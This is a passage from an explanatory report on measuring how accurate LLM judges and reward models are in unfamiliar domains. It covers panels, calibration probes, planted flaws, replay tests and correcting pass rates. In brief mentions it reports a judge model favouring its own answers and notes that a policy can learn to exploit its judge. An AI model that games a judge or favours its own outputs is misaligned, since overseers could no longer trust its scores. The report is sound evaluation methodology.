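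Mixing strong and weak judges reduces the overlap. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding the five small open models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes on RewardBench from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5 per cent of the time, but the three judges in the last group of the table reached 93.3 per cent on their own. A panel with more effective votes can therefore be less accurate, and the developer would need labels to know which panel to use.

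Researchers disagree about why models fail together. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) attributes most of it to some questions being harder than others. Adjusting for difficulty reduced the typical correlation between models to about zero. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but most of the gap remained. This could be because the two studies measured difficulty differently. Kohli used how much people disagreed, whereas Zinner fitted a statistical model to the AI models' own answers. Zinner's method can count a question as hard because the models share a misconception about it.

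The agreement formula can overestimate accuracy whether judges' errors are correlated because of shared misconceptions or because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose judges are 95 per cent accurate on easy pairs and 55 per cent accurate on hard ones, with equal numbers of each and no shared misconceptions. Their overall accuracy is 75 per cent, but any two of them agree on 70.5 per cent of pairs, from which the formula estimates an accuracy of 82 per cent.

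### Panels compared with human experts

Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels on peer review, which is closer to the tasks that lack labels. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences, and compared the results with the original human reviews. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But the scores of all eight together were only as good as those of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's. Even pooled, the eight reviews left out 33 to 47 per cent of the weaknesses that people had named.

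When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Nine models then acted as the final decision-maker. All nine contradicted the conference on 11.2 per cent of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8 per cent when they read human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference had based its decisions on them. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

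This study uses human reviews as its reference. Its main measure of missed weaknesses doesn't count valid problems that only the models found, so it can't show whether a panel's reviews are worse overall.

A panel can help find faults even when its votes add little. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Pooling works because only one system has to find an error, whereas a vote requires most of them to find it. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Pooling would also combine the systems' false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

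In one medical study, a panel of three AI models ranked AI systems in an order that had almost no relation to specialists' ranking. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 149 physicians compared answers to real questions that doctors had asked in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The three general models then judged the same pairs. Averaged over five criteria, the correlation with the physicians' ranking was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The correlation for the panel of all three was −0.067.

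That figure is less precise than it looks. It is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in reverse. Four systems make six pairs, or 30 across the five criteria, so −0.067 means the panel ranked 14 pairs in the physicians' order and 16 in reverse. Some of those reversals are barely mistakes, because the physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally accurate. The models also generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, so its own lead may not hold elsewhere.

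The panel still did worse than two of its three members. Without the physicians' ratings, a developer could not have reliably told that Gemini alone was a better choice, because a judge that disagrees with the other two may be right.

Disagreement between models does help a developer decide what to check first. In *ReviewMap* (2026), three open models classified 470 comments from paper reviews by what each comment does, such as criticising or asking a question. They were unanimous on 401. The panel differed from the human reference on 17 of those (4 per cent), compared with 30 of the other 69 (43 per cent). Checking only the disputed comments, 15 per cent of the total, would have found nearly two thirds of the mismatches but missed the other 17.

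Even a panel that agrees closely with people can err in one direction. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the panel and a human annotator agreed on 127 of 132 decisions about whether a review had caught a planted error. In the other five, the panel gave credit and the annotator did not.

### Stated confidence, ensembles and probes

A single judge can also estimate its own uncertainty. The simplest method is to ask it for a percentage confidence along with its verdict. Another is to run the judge ten times with some randomness and use the share of runs that give the most common verdict as the confidence. If the judge picks answer A in eight runs, its confidence in A is 80 per cent.

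A probe instead uses the judge's internal state to predict whether a verdict is correct. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) fit a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the last token the judge has processed. Training minimises the average of (q − y)², where q is the predicted probability that the verdict is correct and y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The probe leaves the judge unchanged and needs about a tenth of the computation of repeated runs.

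Confidence is well calibrated if verdicts with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. To measure calibration error, researchers group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The researchers trained the probes on one collection of labelled pairs, then tested them on two benchmarks not used in training.

| Judge | Source of confidence | Same collection as training | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
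|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Stated | 13.1 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| | Ten runs | 20.2 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| | Probe | 2.5 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B | Stated | 10.8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| | Ten runs | 13.7 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| | Probe | 2.8 | 5.9 | 10.6 |

*Calibration error in percentage points for two of the judges Radharapu and colleagues tested. The third column uses held-out pairs with objectively correct answers.*

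The probes' errors at least doubled on both new benchmarks. The probes still did better than the alternatives on JudgeBench, which is hard, but did worse on RewardBench, which is easier. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are usually overconfident, which looks like good calibration where they are right most of the time. A judge that always reports 90 per cent confidence is off by 2 points where its accuracy is 92 per cent, and by 30 points where its accuracy is 60 per cent. The probes give lower confidence estimates, which are too low on easy material. To tell which kind of error to expect, a developer has to know roughly how accurate the judge is in the new domain, which is what the developer was trying to estimate.

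A probe needs labelled verdicts because it learns from examples of the judge being right and wrong. Training it on a panel's consensus instead would teach it to predict when the judge agrees with the panel. The new benchmarks also contained familiar kinds of task, such as mathematics and code, so a probe that works on them may fail on explanations of an ageing alloy, where the judge's errors could involve quite different internal states.

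Developers can train several copies of a reward model on the same preference data from different random starting points and treat a wide spread in their scores as a sign of uncertainty. The scores may diverge on unfamiliar text because the training data did not determine how to score it. But if longer answers usually won in the training data, every copy can learn to favour length, and the copies will then agree closely even when they are wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested a similar idea with two LLM judges that differed only in the random seed used in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second copy added only 0.11 effective votes to the panel.

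### Repetition, order and paraphrase

A consistency check changes something that should not affect the verdict. Suppose a judge sees every pair of answers in both orders and reverses its choice on 20 per cent of the pairs. If one answer in each pair is better, one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10 per cent of all its verdicts are wrong. The same argument applies to repeated runs, and to paraphrases that do not change the merits of the answers.

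These are minimum error rates, and a judge that passes a check may still have a high error rate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict in either order and on every repetition, and passes most paraphrase tests. In Zhou and Li's tests, two judges with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in how consistently they ranked answers to reworded requests.

*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) has an even clearer example. Six AI reviewers rated 150 papers from ICLR 2026, which accepted 27.4 per cent of its submissions. The two most consistent reviewers, Jev and Anthropic's Sonnet, changed their rating in only 5 and 6 per cent of cases when they reviewed a paper again. Yet Jev rated at least 80 per cent of the papers "weak accept" or higher, while Sonnet did so for at most 17 per cent. They can't both be applying the conference's standard, even though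 each is consistent.

Results on repetition also depend on the number of repeats. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports on a University of Auckland study in which the steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave ten identical scores to 56.5 per cent of papers. This figure can't be compared directly with a 5 per cent change between two reviews, because ten repeats give a score more chances to change. A judge that departs from its usual score 5.5 per cent of the time would produce almost the same result (0.945^10 is 0.57). A developer who compares judges should use the same number of repeats for each and look at how much the scores change as well as how often.

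### Distance from the training data

A developer using a reward model can check whether new material resembles the model's training data. One way is to average the model's internal representations of the training answers and measure how far each new answer's representation lies from that average, adjusting for how widely the training representations spread in each direction. If the bank's patches lie much further out than any Python patch in the training set, the model's accuracy on Python is weak evidence of its accuracy on the bank's patches.

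Distance measures how unfamiliar material is, and a judge can still be right about unfamiliar material. In Clymer and colleagues' tests, reward models often handled a large change of subject but failed on simple instructions with a tempting wrong answer. A small distance can also mislead if the model represents good and bad patches similarly, as with DIAL. For most LLM judges, the developer can't calculate distance because the company behind the model has not released its training data.

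### A screening procedure without ground truth

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), DeShong, Kannan and colleagues combined several of these checks into a procedure for choosing judges before experts get involved. They tried it on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, with five judges scoring the coach's feedback on seven measures. Two judges were commercial models, which the paper calls hosted judges, and three were open models that a university could run itself.

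The procedure has six stages. The developer first decides what a judge can reasonably score, then looks for missing, duplicated or constant scores. In the third stage, the developer compares each open judge with the hosted judges, and in the fourth, tests whether any judge favours its own model family. In the fifth, the developer checks whether the choice between two versions of the coach depends on which judge scores them. In the sixth, experts grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores.

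The early stages revealed that some of one coach's answers had been cut off, which had affected its scores, and that one hosted judge reported hallucinations no other judge saw. Two open judges passed the third stage on six of the seven measures, and no judge met the criterion for favouring its own family. Across the five judges and seven measures, one version of the coach led in 29 of the 35 combinations, but under the procedure's rule this wasn't enough to call it better on any measure. This caution is sensible because results from judges that share mistakes aren't independent.

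The third stage is weaker than it may appear. An open judge passes if the test detects no difference between its agreement with the hosted judges and their agreement with each other. Differences are harder to detect with fewer examples, so a developer with very little data could approve almost any judge. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference is not evidence that two judges are equivalent, and that judges can agree and still be inaccurate.

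The expert stage has been proposed but not carried out. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training examples and reference answers, and no dental hygienist has checked them. One hosted judge's reports of hallucinations could therefore be false alarms, or that judge could be the only one of the five that detected the coach's mistakes.

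## Testing a judge before it is relied on

Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires some known answers, which the dental study still lacked. A developer can get them first from labels in older domains, then by planting flaws in good work, then from past work whose outcome is now known, and finally by paying experts in the target domain. Costs rise roughly in that order, so the developer can drop a judge that fails an early test before paying for the next test.

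### Holding out whole domains

If a developer picks test items at random, every domain ends up in both the training set and the test set, so the result only shows how the judge does on domains it was trained on. To imitate a new domain, the developer has to leave one domain out of training, test the judge on it, and repeat this for each domain. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies this test to a system that picks a panel of LLM judges for each item. On one task, the system beat fixed panels and single judges on all three held-out sources. On other tasks, its success depended on how varied the training data were and which source was held out.

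An average over domains can hide a complete failure in one of them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' predictions with the actual results of 288 model-proposed changes to machine-learning programs. It measured the match by R², which is 1 when predictions and outcomes line up perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.38 over all eight tasks, but 0.81 on one of them and 0.02 on another, even though all eight were data-science contests, which most people would count as a single domain.

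With enough held-out domains, the developer can plot accuracy against distance from the training data and use the trend to predict accuracy in the new domain, though the prediction will usually be imprecise. For example, if five held-out domains lie at distances of 1 to 5 and their accuracies are typically 6 points off a straight line, the 95 per cent range for another domain is about 21 points either side of the line at distance 3 and 28 points either side at distance 6. With 20 domains spread over the same distances, the range at distance 6 is still about 15 points either side.

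The trend may also not stay linear. If it did, a judge that starts at 90 per cent and loses 6 points per step would fall below chance before distance 8, but accuracy could level off first or collapse sooner, and the plot can't show which. The trend is therefore useful between the nearest and furthest held-out domains, but predictions beyond the furthest are guesses. Distance also misses much of what makes a case hard, as the traps in GENIES showed, and the plot leaves out cases like the alloy, which nobody could label.

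### Giving the judge flawed work

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long answers. Experts confirmed the sound answers and, in most of the datasets, described the errors in the rest. Models made some of the errors while answering questions normally, as with 319 medical questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. The researchers planted other errors. For graduate-level science questions, a model drafted arguments for wrong answers, and experts revised most of the drafts to make the errors subtler.

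A judge can be tested on whether it notices that something is wrong and whether it can identify the error. In some fields, even experts found it much harder to identify the error than to notice that something was wrong.

| Material | Telling sound from flawed | Naming the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57.7 | 34.4 |
| Arguments about code | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Legal arguments | 89.5 | 58.7 |
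| Surgical arguments | 91.1 | 84.6 |
| Arguments about Lojban grammar | 92.3 | 86.7 |

*Percentage of cases in which human experts matched the reference in Recchia and colleagues' tests. The surgical figures are for the majority vote of three clinicians.*

Lojban is an artificial language with few speakers, so it is the closest match here to the bank's programming language. Every model did much worse than the experts on Lojban, although the best models matched or beat experts on several of the other datasets. These models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, are old now, but newer ones may also do poorly in fields with little text to learn from.

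A judge's expectations can affect the result. One clinician agreed with the answer key on 46 per cent of the first 149 medical questions. On the other 170, when the clinicians knew that the model usually got such questions wrong, this clinician's agreement rose to 58 per cent, but the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. A test should therefore include sound work, without revealing how much, and count the judge's false alarms.

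*Auditing AI peer reviewers* shows how much the field matters. It uses 357 errors planted in 30 papers. Half the papers are in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and all are newer than the models' training data.

| Reviewer | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22.2 | 28.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
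| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11.1 | 26.7 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Skepthical, which must read the cited papers | 46.7 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 76.7 |

*Percentage of planted errors found.*

With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 found three times the share of citation errors in machine learning that it found in astrophysics. General knowledge of the field was enough to catch 14 of the 45 citation errors in machine learning but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics, and the models also seem to know the machine-learning literature better. Skepthical, which retrieves each cited paper, did about equally well in both fields, so forcing a judge to look things up may help in an unfamiliar domain. On clean copies of the papers, most reviewers raised few false alarms, except about mathematics. Of the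 leading systems' complaints about mathematics, 30 per cent were false in the astrophysics papers and 67 per cent in the machine-learning papers.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons instead of reviews. It took 1,858 experiment designs from published papers and put one methodological flaw into a copy of each, typically changing 2 per cent of the text. Claude Opus 5 chose the original in both presentation orders 77.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Models often chose flawed designs that gave more detail or followed common practice. One model preferred a design that leaked information through its captions, because the design disclosed the leak.

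Ebadian and colleagues estimate from a human check that 86 per cent of their items are valid. If Opus 5 was only guessing on the invalid items, its accuracy on the valid ones was about 87 per cent, so the invalid items may explain part of its apparent weakness. The items are also harder than average because the team removed those that a group of models had already solved.

Planted flaws can also be too easy. Litvak had to replace a first set of errors because models found them immediately. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every review system it tested did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. A low score on planted flaws is therefore a good reason to reject a judge, but a high score is weaker evidence that it will catch real mistakes. Planting mistakes that people in the domain make helps. For example, an engineer at the bank could take 50 accepted patches, replace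 the approved rounding routine in each with an equivalent one, and check whether the judge flags the change, which breaks an unwritten rule.

### Replaying the past

In a replay test, a judge ranks old work as if it were new, and the developer compares the ranking with what happened later. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) applies this test to 200 AI-generated research ideas. An idea scored well if it resembled papers from the following 30 months that had many citations or appeared at leading conferences. Among ideas from a system that could search the literature, those that an LLM judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. However, an idea that resembles no later paper scores zero, so the scoring itself penalizes originality.

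The model that generated the ideas may also have read some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate, because Jiang split the literature at June 2023 and the model's training data ran to December 2023.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a model with no leaked knowledge gives an experiment a 60 per cent chance of success, and the experiment succeeds. The squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. A partial memory of the result might move the forecast halfway to the correct answer, to 80 per cent, which would cut the squared error by three quarters, to 0.2², or 0.04.

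Developers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie instead compared scores on earlier and later events that all came after the cutoff, so the models could not have memorised them. Four of the five leading models still looked contaminated, because they legitimately knew more about the period just after their training ended than about later months.

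Separating leakage from such knowledge requires outside information. An evaluator can look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the judge's cutoff, or compare the judge with a control model whose training ended before the test period began. If the judge's error rises by 0.05 after its cutoff and the control's rises by 0.02 over the same dates, leakage accounts for the 0.03 difference, provided that both models' legitimate knowledge goes out of date at the same rate.

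*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) both report that telling a modern model to ignore what it learned later is unreliable. Searches with a date filter can also let later text through. Some researchers therefore train models only on old text. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a family of models of scientific text, one for each year from 2013 to 2025. With a scoring layer trained on preference data from the same period, the 2015 model could rank that year's explanations of why alloys weaken, and the ranking could be checked against the result of a ten-year experiment begun then. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) offers a way to check such a model's cutoff, which is to ask about 2,344 historical events and see whether it can recall any from after that date. But these models are far less capable than a current LLM judge, so their results are weak evidence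 about the judge a developer plans to use.

Where outcomes arrive quickly, it is safer to test a judge on new ones. Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments after the models had proposed them, so the results could not have been in the models' training data. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt 82 per cent of the time, but all five models underestimated the size of large effects. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) instead draws its test questions from papers published after the models' cutoffs. This costs less than running new experiments, but each new model has to be tested on a fresh set of papers.

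The developer should also decide in advance which outcome to test the judge against. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranks five ways of using LLMs as reviewers, and the ranking differs depending on whether it is based on agreement with human scores, citations or conference decisions. On 126 papers, human review scores correlated with citations at 0.568, compared with 0.380 for the best LLM method.

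### Buying expert labels

To measure accuracy in the target domain itself, experts have to judge a random sample of the outputs the judge will face. If the judge agrees with the experts on a share p of n pairs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A p near 0.7 is realistic for difficult work. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 14 LLM judges agreed with researchers' preferences between research proposals 60 to 73 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent agreement, 100 labels give a margin of about 9 points either way, and 400 labels give about 4.5. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* reported a median of 29 minutes per question, and at that rate 400 labels would take 193 hours.

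Many published checks are much smaller. The judge Artiles and colleagues used for research reports agreed with the majority of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 49 to 94 per cent.

The formula holds only if the cases are independent. If the bank takes ten patches from each of ten projects, and the judge's results within a project have a correlation of 0.1, the 100 labels give as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 53, independent labels. The margin of error grows from 9 points to 12. Small samples also make it hard to compare judges. If two judges give different verdicts on a quarter of the pairs, 100 labels measure the difference in their accuracy to within about 10 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance.

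Labels can also improve the judge. *JudgePanel* (2026) suggests using 200 to 500 labels to adapt a judge to a new domain. The developer should set the test labels aside before training, because a judge will seem more accurate than it is when tested on the labels it was trained on.

### Correcting a pass rate

Often the developer wants to know how much of a model's work is acceptable, and has a judge pass or fail thousands of outputs. The judge will pass some bad outputs and fail some good ones. Call the share of good outputs it passes the true-positive rate (TPR) and the share of bad outputs it passes the false-positive rate (FPR). If a share t of the outputs is really good, then

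observed pass rate = TPR × t + FPR × (1 − t), which rearranges to t = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 0.9, an FPR of 0.2 and an observed pass rate of 55 per cent, the true pass rate is 0.35 / 0.7, or 50 per cent. But perhaps the developer measured the TPR and FPR on Python, and the judge is more lenient with the bank's language, where it passes 40 per cent of bad patches. The true pass rate would then be 0.15 / 0.5, or 30 per cent. The judge's verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which estimate is right.

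Error rates measured in the right domain are also uncertain. If the developer measures an FPR of 0.2 on only 50 bad patches, the margin of error is 11 percentage points, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 41 to 57 per cent. The formula magnifies such errors more when TPR and FPR are closer together.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, reduce this noise with a constrained likelihood method. It combines a small set of outputs with both expert and judge verdicts and a much larger set with only the judge's. The method finds the true rate, TPR and FPR that together make all these verdicts most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within ranges that the expert labels support. If the judge passed 10 of 50 bad outputs, for example, the allowed range for FPR would be roughly 15 to 28 per cent.

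In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this cut the average squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with other methods. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately cut the error by up to about 30 per cent. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of expert labels, so these reductions are equivalent to having at most about 10 and 43 per cent more labels.

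The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same distribution. If the expert labels came from Python, the allowed range of 15 to 28 per cent would exclude the bank's true 40 per cent, and more unlabelled patches would only make the developer more certain of a wrong answer. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

### When the answer key is wrong

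For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. They initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong because the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. They found these errors when they consulted the specialists again, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

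Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem in six physics benchmarks. Experts examined 308 apparent errors and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. The model's 6 per cent share is probably not typical, because on four of the benchmarks the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and those questions are more likely to have faulty keys.

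A faulty key also makes good judges look more alike. Suppose 10 per cent of the key's verdicts on pairs are wrong, and the judges' errors are unrelated to the key's. A judge with a true accuracy of 95 per cent will score 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86 per cent. A judge with a true accuracy of 80 per cent will score 74 per cent. But a judge that made exactly the same mistakes as the key would score 100 per cent, although its true accuracy was 90 per cent.

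Experts can recheck the cases where the judge and the key disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did. But rechecking only those cases can raise the judge's score and never lower it, because nobody checks the cases where both give the same wrong verdict. Experts should also recheck a random sample of the agreements, without seeing either verdict.

### What developers have published

Some developers have published corrections to answer keys. Ansari and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a public report on the models' abilities and risks that includes expert corrections to CritPt, one of the six physics benchmarks. They also cite OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks. Such work makes test scores more accurate, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the reward models and LLM judges that scored the model during training. OpenAI came closer with GDPval,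 for which it reported how often its automated grader agreed with professionals.

A more useful system card would report each judge's true and false positive rates in every domain where the developer relied on it, with the number of expert labels used to calculate each rate. It would also include results on domains left out of the judge's training and identify the version of the policy that generated the test outputs, since a judge's error rates can change as the policy learns to exploit it.

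### When to refer a case to an expert

Even a judge with good average accuracy can't decide every case, so the developer needs a rule for when to consult an expert. If an expert verdict costs $50 and a wrong verdict does $500 of damage, it pays to consult a reliable expert whenever the judge's chance of being wrong exceeds 10 per cent. Applying this rule requires a confidence score that tracks the judge's accuracy in the target domain. In Ebadian and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's reported confidence was high on every item, so no threshold could have separated its correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

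*The Formalism Trap* (2026) instead trains a separate model to predict when an LLM judge will fail, and tests it on domains left out of training. Only about 9 per cent of cases were failures. At the default threshold, 28 per cent of the cases the model flagged were real failures, and a much stricter threshold raised this to 91 per cent. But a stricter threshold also tends to miss more failures, and choosing it requires labelled examples. A developer who used the same threshold in a new domain would need labels there to check that it still worked.

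The referral also has to add something the judge lacked. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a panel of three models decided whether each review had caught a planted error, and uncertain cases were referred to one model that could read the full paper. About 35 per cent of cases were referred, but this changed only 2.7 per cent of all verdicts, or one for every 13 referrals. The panel may usually have been right, but the model that took the referrals had also been on the panel, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

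Experts should also check a random sample of the judge's high-confidence verdicts, because otherwise mistakes among them will go undetected. Suppose the judge decides 8,000 cases without referring them to experts, and experts then check a random 400 of these and find 20 wrong. About 5 per cent of the 8,000 verdicts are wrong, give or take 2 points, so the referral rule missed several hundred mistakes.

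Referral can't settle the alloy comparisons, so the developer would have to leave them out of training until the experiment is finished.
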